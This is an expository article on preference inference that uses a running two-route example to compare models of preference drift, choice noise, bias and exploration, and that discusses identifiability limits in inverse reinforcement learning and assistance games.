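# Telling preference drift from noise, bias and exploration in human behaviour

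## The question and the models it is asked in

Preference inference means using a person's behaviour to work out what they want. Recommender systems, household robots and software assistants rely on it, and economists have been doing it since at least the 1970s. It gets harder when the behaviour changes partway through, because the person may now want something else, or may want the same thing and have acted differently for another reason.

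An assistant logs 40 choices by one person between the same two options, A and B. The person takes A in 15 of the first 20 choices and in 8 of the last 20. It is difficult to tell from this record whether the person's preference drifted or whether the change came from noise, bias or exploration.

Suppose A is a quiet route home and B a faster, busier one. One explanation is preference drift, a gradual or sudden change over time in how much the person values things. For example, the person used to care about quiet and now cares more about getting home early. A second is choice noise, random variation in choices while the underlying values stay fixed. In this case, the person likes the two routes about equally throughout, and the two counts differ by chance. A third is systematic bias, a regular, repeatable departure from the choices that would best serve fixed preferences. The person may tend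 to tap whichever route the screen lists first, for instance. A constant bias would affect both halves of the record the same way, so this explanation also requires a change in the situation, such as the order of the list. The fourth is exploration, choosing an option to learn how good it is. In this case, the person hardly knew route B and spent the later evenings finding out how good it was.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, but comparing them requires a model that links what a person values to what the person does.

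### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Researchers usually start from a Markov decision process, a model of choosing over time. At each step the person is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that bears on the choice. The person takes an action, receives a reward (a number for how good the result is to that person) and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

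The reward parameter θ is the set of weights the person places on each feature of an outcome. For the two routes, the weights could be 2 for quiet and 0.1 for each minute saved. If B saves ten minutes, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. If the weight on minutes rises to 0.3, B is worth 3, so the person now does better with B. This change in the weights is preference drift, and the subscript in θ_t allows for it by letting the parameter vary over time.

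Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of econometrics that developed separately and arrived at similar mathematics. In the largest published real-world application they know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

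The literature uses the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all errors and biases. The assistant observes only the resulting behaviour, so anything it concludes about θ depends on what it assumes about the planner.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The simplest planner always picks the best option, so each choice requires a reward under which the chosen option is worth at least as much as the one the person passed over. This model fails on this record because the 23 choices of A require A to be at least as good as B, while the 17 choices of B require the opposite. The only fixed reward that fits is one on which the two routes tie exactly. A single slip in 40 choices would have forced the same tie. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning did assume optimal behaviour, but as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Effect of Modeling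 Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, several groups with different motivations soon converged on the same replacement.

That replacement is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. Tonight's route has no bearing on tomorrow's, so in the running example Q is just the reward of the route. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. With only two options the formula becomes

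P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [Q(A) − Q(B)]))

Take the first set of weights, on which A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. At β = 0 the person takes A with probability 0.50, a coin toss. At β = 1 the probability is 0.73, and at β = 3 it is 0.95. Over 20 evenings that comes to 10, about 15 and about 19 choices of A on average. As β grows without limit the person always takes A. Only the gap in value matters, so the model makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones: with β back at 1, a gap of 3 also gives 0.95. (Symbols vary. Some papers write α or 1/β for this coefficient, and Rawat and Rust use β for something else entirely, the rate at which future rewards lose weight.)

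In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the exponential, rather than some other rising curve, from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They take this to mean that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice meet that condition. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, on the grounds that any other would add assumptions about the person. This is always the Boltzmann distribution.

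With two options the average already fixes the probabilities, so an example of the maximum-entropy principle needs at least three. Suppose the options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person averages 1.5, a shortfall ε of 0.5. The person could reach this average by splitting evenly between the best and middle options, or by taking the best option three times in four and the worst one otherwise. The maximum-entropy pattern gives the three options probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, which is the Boltzmann formula with β of about 0.83. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, which approaches infinity as ε approaches zero, is 0 for a person who chooses at random, and approaches minus infinity as the person comes closer to always picking the worst option.

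This is a decent argument for using the formula when we know only how far a person falls short on average, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Simon's satisficer takes options above a threshold, which is a stricter condition than an average. Once we know something more, such as that the person favours whatever comes first on a list, the argument for the most spread-out distribution no longer holds.

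Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always makes the best choice but responds to circumstances that the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a parcel to collect. If these unseen influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices. A low β then measures how much the observer doesn't know, rather than how careless the person is. We cannot tell from the record of choices which explanation is right, but the difference matters for an assistant, because a careless person may want help with choosing, while an assistant that lacks context needs to learn more about the person's circumstances.

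The formula also caught on because it is convenient. It has one free parameter, β, and gives every choice some probability. Jeon and colleagues show that it covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off. β gets less attention than it deserves. Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work often leaves it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixes it at a heuristic value.

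### One θ for the whole record

The model also usually has a single θ for all the data. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes the common assumption that behaviour is noisily optimal for a set of stationary preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds the assumption of static preferences throughout existing methods for aligning AI systems with what people want.

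Under this assumption, θ and β never change, so each of the 40 choices in the running record has the same probability of going to A, and their order does not affect the calculation. An assistant fitting this model would use only the total, 23 out of 40, and infer a mild preference for A. It would reach the same conclusion if the 23 choices of A had been scattered evenly from start to finish. The assumption commits the assistant to attributing any variation in the choices to choice noise before it sees the data.

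The standard model does not cover exploration either. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to pick the best option, not learning or exploration. Their example is a viewer who tries several film genres before finding out that thrillers are their favourite. To model such a person, the researchers keep the Boltzmann formula but replace the true reward with the person's current estimate of it. They assume that this estimate approaches the truth over time, so behaviour changes while the true reward stays the same.

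Whether that counts as a change in θ depends on how θ is defined, and the literature does not agree on a definition. Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a viewer who discovers thrillers has a new θ. If θ includes only what the person values, the viewer's θ has not changed. The narrower definition is more useful here because the broad one counts learning as drift, and the question is how to tell them apart.

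A model is misspecified when none of the explanations it allows is true. The one-θ model is misspecified both for a person whose preferences drift and for a person who is still learning. A poor fit would therefore suggest that the model is missing something, but not whether that is drift or learning.

### Identifiable, and estimable from 40 choices

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use the term in this sense and treat identifiability as a property of the model that generates the choices, regardless of the algorithm later used to learn from them. They require only a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, because the exact values often can't be recovered.

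The two-route example shows why. Under the Boltzmann model with a fixed θ, unlimited choices between A and B would reveal the probability of choosing A, and from that the product of β and the value gap, but not either factor alone. For example, a gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 2 with β = 1.

Even an identifiable quantity can be hard to estimate from little data. Suppose β is known to be 1, which makes the gap identifiable, and the true gap is 1. Over 20 choices, it would be unremarkable for a person to choose A anywhere from 11 to 18 times. An observer who saw 11 choices of A would estimate the gap at 0.2, and one who saw 18 would estimate it at 2.2. More choices would solve this problem, but they would not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. Knox and colleagues therefore treat the two problems separately, first with proofs about infinite data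 and then with experiments on finite sets of real and simulated preferences.

An assistant with a record of only 40 of a person's choices faces both difficulties at once. The sample is small, and some of the ambiguity between preference drift, noise, bias and exploration would remain even with 40 million choices.

### The assistant's problem

Besides watching the person, the assistant has to act for their benefit, for example by suggesting a route, without knowing θ. The usual formal setting is an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as one in which a human and an assistant act to increase one shared reward. Only the human's policy can depend on θ, because the assistant never observes it.

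The textbook version of an assistance game keeps θ fixed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), for example, defines it as a static parameter that only the human observes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change between rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on the two actions and the preference. Two assumptions make the assistant's task easier. It learns the reward after each round, which a log of choices alone does not contain, and the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect what the person comes to want. Carroll and colleagues drop the second assumption, and in their model the next θ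 depends on the current one and on the AI system's action.

All of these models are related to the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision maker must act without seeing the full state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an online shop that cannot see a customer's age or gender and must rely on what is in the cart. For the assistant, the hidden part is θ_t and the evidence is the person's choices. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each choice given θ_t, but the model also needs a rule for how θ_t changes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes such a rule as a separate transition function for the hidden parameter. If the parameter is held constant, its model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

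In a simple example of that rule, β = 1 and the assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. The person takes A. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief that A is better rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If θ is fixed, that belief carries over unchanged to the next evening. If the assistant allows a one-in-ten chance that the preference flips overnight, it starts the next evening at 0.68. Over many evenings, this adjustment makes old choices count for less than recent ones. How fast they fade depends entirely on the assumed chance of a flip, which the assistant must get from outside this calculation.

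The hidden part can also include the person's biases. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant gives advice while keeping beliefs about the person's reward parameters and biases, and it updates both from the same observations. This fits the running record more closely, since the same 40 choices have to serve as evidence about both the values and the planner.

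Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget the rule and help her order fast food. They ask whether the assistant should serve the earlier or the later Alice. A prior question is whether she has changed her mind or is giving in to a craving that she would still disown. An assistant that mistakes a real change for noise or a lapse keeps serving preferences the person no longer has. If it mistakes noise, bias or exploration for a real change, it discards a good estimate of the person's preferences and may start steering them towards something they never came to want.

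## Writing the rival explanations as probability models

To compare the explanations, the assistant needs to write each one as a model that gives the 40 choices a probability. An explanation gains support when it makes the record more probable than its rivals do. The Boltzmann formula supplies the probability of each choice, and all it needs is permission for its parts to change over time:

P_t(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_t g_t))

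Here g_t is the gap in value between routes A and B on evening t, and it is determined by θ_t. The models below differ in how β_t and θ_t can change from one evening to the next.

Drift models have to limit how θ_t moves. If it could take any value on any evening, the assistant could assume a huge gap in favour of whichever option the person took that evening, and any record of choices would then have a probability of 1. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that when preferences may vary freely over time, one person's series of choices has no empirical implications.

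### Five models

The first model is the standard one, with θ and β both fixed.

A second model keeps θ fixed and lets β change. The person still prefers the quiet route but picks it less reliably, perhaps because they are tired or the app has a confusing new screen. One way to model this is to make β a function of the state, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) does. A falling β pulls the probability of A towards 0.5 but never below it, because the person still prefers A.

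In a third model, θ jumps. Each evening the person's weights change to new values with a small probability h, and otherwise stay the same. A new job with a fixed start time could cause a jump like this.

In the fourth model, θ moves in small random steps, so tonight's weights are last night's plus a little noise. If the steps are zero, this is the same as the first model. If the product of β and the gap moves by about 0.34 a night, it will typically end up about 1.5 from its starting point after 20 nights, enough to turn a clear preference for A into a mild one for B. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, combine drifting parameters of this kind with a separate chance of error in each response.

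Small changes in θ can still change choices abruptly. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, gives an example with three gambles: a 50% chance of $100, a 58% chance of $92 and a 66% chance of $84. A single parameter sets how the person turns probabilities into decision weights. When it is 0.65, the person ranks the $84 gamble first and the $100 gamble last. As it falls to 0.50, the three pairwise preferences reverse one at a time, until the $100 gamble ranks first and the $84 gamble last.

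The fifth model redraws θ at every choice. Economists usually use a version called mixed logit, in which the weights vary randomly across people. *MixDPO* (2026) applies it to aligning AI systems with people's preferences. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (Krueger, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) says the standard practice is to let tastes differ between people but hold them constant for each person. It adds a second layer, in which each choice a person makes has its own weights, drawn from a normal distribution around that person's average. The draws are independent, so once the person's average is known, last night's weights don't help predict tonight's.

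Systematic bias and exploration fit into the same formula. A bias towards the first item on a list adds a term to g_t, and exploration replaces the true values with the person's current estimates.

### Response noise and preference noise

The first and fifth models both have randomness in them, but in different places. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call the first kind response noise. The person's weights give each option a value, and the noise comes in afterwards, as a random amount added to those values. They call the second kind preference noise, where the weights themselves fluctuate from one trial to the next. A person can have both, in which case the probability of choosing A is the Boltzmann probability averaged over all the values θ might take:

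P(A) = average over θ of 1 / (1 + exp(−β g(θ)))

Bhatia and Loomes show that even when both kinds of noise are symmetric, the option a person chooses most often may not be the one they usually prefer. In their example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. The person values an amount x at x^α, so they prefer the sure $5 whenever α is below 1. Suppose α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The person then prefers the sure $5 in 60% of trials, but with response noise added, they take the gamble in 53% of trials. If α stayed at its average of 0.9, they would take the gamble in 43% of trials with the same response noise.

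This happens because the value gap is not symmetric in α. When the person prefers the gamble, they may prefer it strongly, but when they prefer the sure thing, the preference is only slight. Response noise therefore often overturns a preference for the sure thing and rarely overturns one for the gamble.

A change in how much someone's preferences fluctuate can look like a change in the preferences themselves. Bhatia and Loomes give the example of a man who takes the gamble 53% of the time and a woman who takes it 47% of the time. If his preferences fluctuate and hers don't, his average α is about 0.90 and hers about 0.95, so he is more risk-averse even though he gambles more often. The two sets of choices could also come from one person, in different halves of a record.

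Evidence supports both preference noise and response noise. Some choices include a dominated option, which is worse in at least one respect and better in none, such as a route that is both noisier and slower. Preference noise alone would never lead anyone to choose that route, because no positive weights on quiet and speed would favour it. People sometimes choose dominated options, though much less often than response noise alone would predict. Bhatia and Loomes also cite model fits that needed both kinds of noise for the best results.

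Response noise also comes in several forms. *Noise in Cognition* separates lapses, where a person makes an unintended response, from noise in the person's estimate of each option. General lapses are equally common however far apart the options are, while noisy estimates cause more inconsistency when the options are close. The noise can also depend on the question. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that if noise differs between choosing between options and putting a value on them, one stable preference can give conflicting answers in the two tasks.

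Brain imaging suggests that the valuation stage is one source of inconsistency. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, scanned 33 people while each made 108 choices among lotteries. None was fully consistent. More severe inconsistencies went with more activity in regions that also tracked the value of the chosen lottery. This is only a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that inconsistency comes mostly from pressing the wrong button. We can't tell from it whether people's weights fluctuated or whether they computed values noisily from fixed weights.

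### When fluctuation counts as drift

If the assistant sees only one pair of options, it cannot distinguish a θ that is redrawn independently every evening from ordinary choice noise. Suppose β is 1 and the gap is equally likely to be 2 in favour of A or 2 in favour of B. The person takes A with probability 0.88 on the first kind of evening and 0.12 on the second, which averages to 0.50. Someone who likes the routes equally and chooses at random also takes A with probability 0.50. In both cases each choice is independent of the earlier ones, so observing more evenings would not help the assistant tell the two people apart.

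Choices between different pairs of options can separate them if one draw of θ covers more than one choice. Suppose that on the same evening the person also picks between a quiet café and a quick one, with the same gap of 2 towards whichever their mood favours. If the mood lasts the evening, the two choices agree 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the person with fixed, equal preferences. If the person's weights are redrawn between choosing the route and choosing the café, the correlation disappears.

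Even then, using several pairs helps in another way, because with a fixed θ and a fixed β, pairs with the same gap must have the same choice probabilities. Suppose one pair of routes differs only in travel time, which the person always weighs the same, and the gap is 1. The person chooses the better route with probability 0.73. Another pair trades quiet against time, and its gap is 3 half the time and −1 the other half. The average gap is also 1, but the person chooses the route that is better on average with probability 0.61.

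This fluctuation isn't drift, because the person's average weights are the same at the end as at the beginning. Changes count as drift only if they persist. In the jump model, h controls how long each set of weights lasts. For the person whose gap is either 2 or −2, h is the chance each evening that the gap is redrawn at random from these two values. At h = 0 the gap never changes, and at h = 1 it is redrawn every evening, which gives the fifth model. At h = 0.1, choices on consecutive evenings match 76% of the time and choices ten evenings apart match 60% of the time. At h = 1, choices match 50% of the time however far apart they are.

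Birnbaum looked for this pattern in an experiment in which 18 people answered three sets of questions about gambles, each 20 times over. For each person and set he correlated the number of reversed preferences between two rounds with the distance between the rounds. Of the 54 correlations, 42 were positive, with a median of 0.51, so people agreed more with their recent choices than with their older ones. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Birnbaum’s (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*, object that his tests have unknown error rates and that the results do not replicate within participants. Birnbaum replies that with so few repetitions one shouldn't expect every person to show a significant result every time, and I think that's fair — 

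the overall pattern is harder to put down to chance than any single correlation. It still doesn't show that θ was what changed, since practice or tiredness could also make nearby rounds more alike.

When preferences persist, past choices help to predict future ones because they carry information about the current θ. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, prove that this puts testable restrictions on behaviour across periods, even if preferences follow an arbitrary random process. The restrictions apply to choice probabilities, which can't be estimated precisely from one short record. Data from many people allow more tests. Kashaev and colleagues studied the lottery choices of 2,135 people. For 8% of them, no fixed utility function could explain their choices. The study could not reject a model in which preferences vary over time.

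Past choices may also change what a person wants. For example, someone who takes route B a few times may grow fond of it. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) models such feedback and proves that no model in which preferences evolve independently of past choices can reproduce it. The five models here leave out this feedback.

### The likelihood of the 40 choices

Suppose the assistant knows that if anything changed, it changed after choice 20, say because the person started a new job that day. It can calculate the likelihood of the record under each model, meaning the probability the model gives to the 40 choices when its adjustable numbers take their best-fitting values. These probabilities are tiny, so their natural logarithms are easier to work with, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

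With constant behaviour the best-fitting probability of A is 23/40, or 0.575:

23 ln 0.575 + 17 ln 0.425 = −27.27

This is barely better than tossing a coin for all 40 choices, which gives −27.73.

Now keep the preference for A fixed and let β change after choice 20. The best-fitting probability for the first half is 15/20, or 0.75. For the second half the model would need 8/20, or 0.40, to match the data, but with a fixed preference for A it can't go below 0.50. The best it can do is set β to zero:

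15 ln 0.75 + 5 ln 0.25 + 20 ln 0.50 = −25.11

If θ jumps instead, the person can come to prefer B, and the probability of A in the second half can fall to 0.40:

15 ln 0.75 + 5 ln 0.25 + 8 ln 0.40 + 12 ln 0.60 = −24.71

The record is about 13 times as probable under a reversed preference as under constant behaviour, but only 1.5 times as probable as under a fixed preference with random choice in the second half, a difference of 0.40 in log-likelihood. That difference comes entirely from the last 20 choices, and a fair coin would give 8 or fewer choices of A in 20 about a quarter of the time.

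The model that redraws θ independently for each choice gives every choice the same averaged probability, so its best log-likelihood is −27.27, the same as for constant behaviour. The small-step model has no single log-likelihood until the assistant fixes or estimates the step size.

A model with more parameters can fit better just because it is more flexible, so a fair comparison includes a penalty for extra parameters. Using the Akaike information criterion amounts to subtracting 1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter fitted.

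| Model, with the change date known | P(A), first half | P(A), second half | Log-likelihood | Numbers fitted | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant behaviour | 0.575 | 0.575 | −27.27 | 1 | −28.27 |
| Fixed preference for A, β free to change | 0.75 | 0.50 | −25.11 | 2 | −27.11 |
| Fixed preference for A, β assumed to be zero in the second half | 0.75 | 0.50 | −25.11 | 1 | −26.11 |
| Reversed preference | 0.75 | 0.40 | −24.71 | 2 | −26.71 |

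If the assistant estimated β for the second half, the reversed-preference model comes out ahead by 0.40. If it had assumed beforehand that the person would choose completely at random, the random-choice model has one fewer parameter to fit and comes out ahead by 0.60. An assistant that thought of random choice only after seeing 8 out of 20 should still count β as a fitted parameter. Both margins are too small to base a decision on.

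The evidence against constant behaviour also depends on the penalty for fitted parameters. The Bayesian information criterion uses a stricter penalty, equal to half the logarithm of the number of choices (here 1.84) for each fitted parameter. With this penalty, the reversed-preference model leads the constant-behaviour model by only 0.72.

### When the date is unknown

Usually nobody tells the assistant when the change happened. It could have happened at any of 39 points in the record, and a model that allows for all of them has to divide its probability among them.

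The result depends on the order of choices within each half, which the counts don't give. For example, the first half could repeat A, B, A, A five times and the second half could repeat B, A, B, A, B four times. With the probabilities from the table, averaging the likelihood over all 39 dates with equal weight lowers the log-likelihood of the reversed preference from −24.71 to −26.41. Its lead over constant behaviour shrinks from 2.57 to 0.86, which the penalty of 1 for its extra number roughly cancels.

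The fixed preference with random choice falls from −25.11 to −26.45. The gap between it and the reversed preference shrinks from 0.40 with a known date to 0.04.

If the assistant instead picked the date where the two sides of the record differ most and treated it as known in advance, it would exaggerate the evidence for a change, because even a record of constant behaviour has a date where the two sides happen to differ most. Psychologists have met a related problem in studying whether making a choice changes what people like. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes a simulation in which people's true preferences never changed, but their ratings and choices were noisy. Selecting pairs of items that people had rated equally was enough to produce an apparent change in preference, in the pattern the leading theory predicted.

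### Where the models disagree

More evenings with the same two routes would help with some of these comparisons, but others need different pairs of options or a different kind of data. *Time Will Tell* (2018), for instance, shows that response times can reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise, which choices alone can't do. For each pair of models, the table gives a prediction on which they differ. "Redrawn θ" means that θ is drawn independently at every choice.

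| Models compared | Prediction on which they differ |
|---|---|
| Constant behaviour and changing β | With changing β, choices between all pairs become more random, or less random, together. |
| Constant behaviour and a jump in θ | After a jump, the choice probabilities for the same pair settle at a new level. |
| Constant behaviour and small steps in θ | With small steps, two choices between the same pair agree less often the further apart they are in time. |
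| Constant behaviour and redrawn θ | With redrawn θ, two pairs with the same average gap can have different choice probabilities. |
| Changing β and a jump in θ | A jump can reverse which option the person usually takes, and it leaves alone any pair that doesn't involve the weights that changed. |
| Changing β and small steps in θ | Small steps can gradually carry a probability past 0.5, while a changing β cannot. |
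| Changing β and redrawn θ | With redrawn θ, choices are as reliable late in the record as they are early on. |
| A jump and small steps in θ | After a jump, all the affected pairs shift on the same date. With small steps, the closest calls tend to reverse first. |
| A jump in θ and redrawn θ | Shuffling the order of the record destroys the evidence for a jump but makes no difference to redrawn θ. |
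| Small steps in θ and redrawn θ | With small steps, last night's choice helps to predict tonight's even when the person's average weights are known. |

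## What the record alone cannot settle

A small sample limited the comparisons so far. But even if the assistant knew the exact probability that the person would take A (0.75 on each of the first 20 evenings and 0.40 on each of the last 20), it could not be certain what had changed, because different combinations of reward and planner lead to the same probabilities. Some of these ambiguities rarely matter to an assistant, but the worst leaves the choice between drift and the other explanations completely open.

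The log-odds of A are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. In the Boltzmann-rational model with two options, they equal β times the value of A minus the value of B. In the running record, they fall by about 1.5, from 1.10 in the first half to −0.41 in the second.

### Weaker preferences or noisier choices

When reward is linear in θ, the gap is θ · d. Here d lists how much the two options differ on each feature, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its difference and adding up the results. For any positive number c,

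log-odds of A = β (θ · d)

= (β / c) (cθ · d)

So only the product βθ affects the choices, just as only the product of β and the gap did earlier. No record of choices can separate a uniform weakening of preferences from a rise in choice noise. The same is true when choices have later consequences, because doubling every reward doubles what the person can expect from any plan.

The table gives the probability of taking the quiet route A when B saves 10 minutes and when B saves 30. It starts from the weights used earlier, 2 for quiet and 0.1 for each minute saved.

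| | β | Weight on quiet | Weight per minute | P(A), B saves 10 | P(A), B saves 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Preferences half as strong | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| More choice noise | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Minutes matter more | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

An assistant that saw only the 10-minute choice could not tell the last three rows apart. The 30-minute choice would distinguish the person who cares more about time, but the other two would still look the same. The ratio of the weights determines how many minutes the person would give up for a quiet trip, which is 20 in the first three rows and about 13 in the last. A change in θ can show in the choices only if it alters such ratios, so it must change the direction of θ as a vector and not just its length.

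The running record has only one pair of routes, but a falling β cannot lower the probability of A below 0.5. If β is positive, the rest of the model is right and the probability really fell to 0.40, then the direction of θ must have changed.

The missing scale is harmless if the assistant only has to recommend the best route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting the Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong β recovers a rescaled reward, which still ranks every policy correctly, and that this is the only error in the model with that guarantee. The scale matters when the assistant has to weigh the person's preferences against something else, such as another passenger's wishes, and when it has to detect drift. If the person gets tired and β halves while the assistant keeps it at 1, the estimated weights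 halve. An assistant that measures drift by how far the weights moved would wrongly report drift, while one that tracks their ratio would not.

Tracking the ratio works only if β is the same in every situation the assistant compares. Suppose the person faces the 10-minute choice when alert, with a β of 2, and the 30-minute choice when tired, with a β of 0.5. The log-odds of A are then 2 and −0.5. An assistant that assumes a β of 1 throughout will infer weights of 3.25 for quiet and 0.125 per minute, a ratio of 26 minutes. If the person's working hours change so that they face the 10-minute choice when tired and the 30-minute choice when alert, the log-odds become 0.5 and −2, and the inferred ratio drops to 14 minutes even though the true ratio was 20 in both cases.

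### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Suppose now that the assistant knows β. Different rewards can still produce the same choices through potential shaping, a change to the reward that adds and later subtracts a value attached to each state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

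Here s′ is the state that follows s, and Φ gives each state an arbitrary number. The discount rate γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step the person waits for it.

Suppose route A passes through a park, Φ is 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. The person gains 9 on entering the park and loses 10 on leaving it one step later. Discounted to the time of entry, that loss is worth 9, so the two cancel. Someone who is indifferent to the park will therefore choose between routes in the same way as someone who loves arriving there and hates leaving. In general, potential shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between those values.

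Skalse and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If route B is jammed one evening in five, and a person values a clear run at 1 and a jam at −2, the average is 0.4. A person who values B at 0.4 with or without a jam would choose in the same way.

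Skalse and Abate show that these ambiguities are harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because every reward that fits the choices ranks all policies in the same order. If the environment changes, even slightly, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the person also values A at 0.4, so they take each route half the time. Roadworks then make jams on B as common as clear runs, and B's average value to the first person falls to −0.5. With β at 1, they now take B only 29% of the time. An assistant that had inferred a flat value of 0.4 would expect no change and might conclude that the person's preferences had drifted.

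Adding the same amount to the value of every option, the simplest case of potential shaping, leaves choices unchanged, so a record of choices between A and B cannot show whether A got worse or B got better. Suppose β is 1 and a person starts out valuing A at 1.1, B at 0 and a scenic route C at 0.5. A might then fall to −0.4 because they stop caring about quiet, or B might rise to 1.5 because they start caring more about time. Either change takes the log-odds of A over B from 1.1 to −0.4, but the person's best route is C after the first change and B after the second.

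Economists often get round this by fixing the reward of one action in each state, usually at zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that this determines all the other rewards if the assistant also knows the discount rate and how the environment works. He calls it a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. But it can mislead when rewards change over time. If the assistant fixes A at zero every evening, it will record any fall in A's value as a rise in B's.

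### Wrong assumptions about the person or the environment

These results assume that the assistant has the right discount rate and the right probabilities for how the environment responds to each action. Skalse and Abate study what happens when either is wrong. They measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where it ranks every policy as the true reward does, to 1, the largest error possible. They prove that however small the mistake in the discount rate or the probabilities, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a point at which the inferred and true rewards have almost nothing in common.

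In the park example, an assistant that assumes a γ of 0.9 might infer a reward of 9 for entering the park and −10 for leaving it, which cancel out after discounting. If the person's γ is 0.95, the two add up to −0.5, and the assistant will conclude that the person wants to avoid the park. With rewards of 900 and −1,000 the error would be −50, and the person's choices don't limit how large these numbers can be.

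This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate don't estimate how often anything like it would happen in practice. An assistant could avoid it by ruling out rewards with huge terms that cancel, but that assumption would also come from outside the record. The mistake itself is probably common, because most methods assume that a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people instead discount hyperbolically, with a steeper drop at first.

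Small errors in the choice probabilities can also be a problem. If a person takes A 51% of the time, the model infers a slight preference for A, and at 49% it infers the opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, but their proof relies on a person who is nearly indifferent, so it wouldn't apply if the assistant could assume that preferences have some minimum strength. That would be a bold assumption for the running record, since someone who takes A in 8 of 20 choices may well be indifferent.

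### Rewards that change over time

The ambiguity is much worse when the reward can change at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) state this result as a lemma in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, crediting earlier work by Cao and colleagues. In the lemma's model, a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational model, the person maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. For a single choice with no later consequences, this gives the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1.

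Take any sequence of policies π_t that gives every action some probability, and any set of numbers ν_t(s), one for each state and time, with ν equal to zero at the end. The policies are then optimal for the rewards

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

where E is the average over the possible next states. The number ν_t(s) is the value of being in state s at time t, meaning everything the person can expect from then on. Each choice of ν gives a different sequence of rewards, so infinitely many sequences fit the same behaviour.

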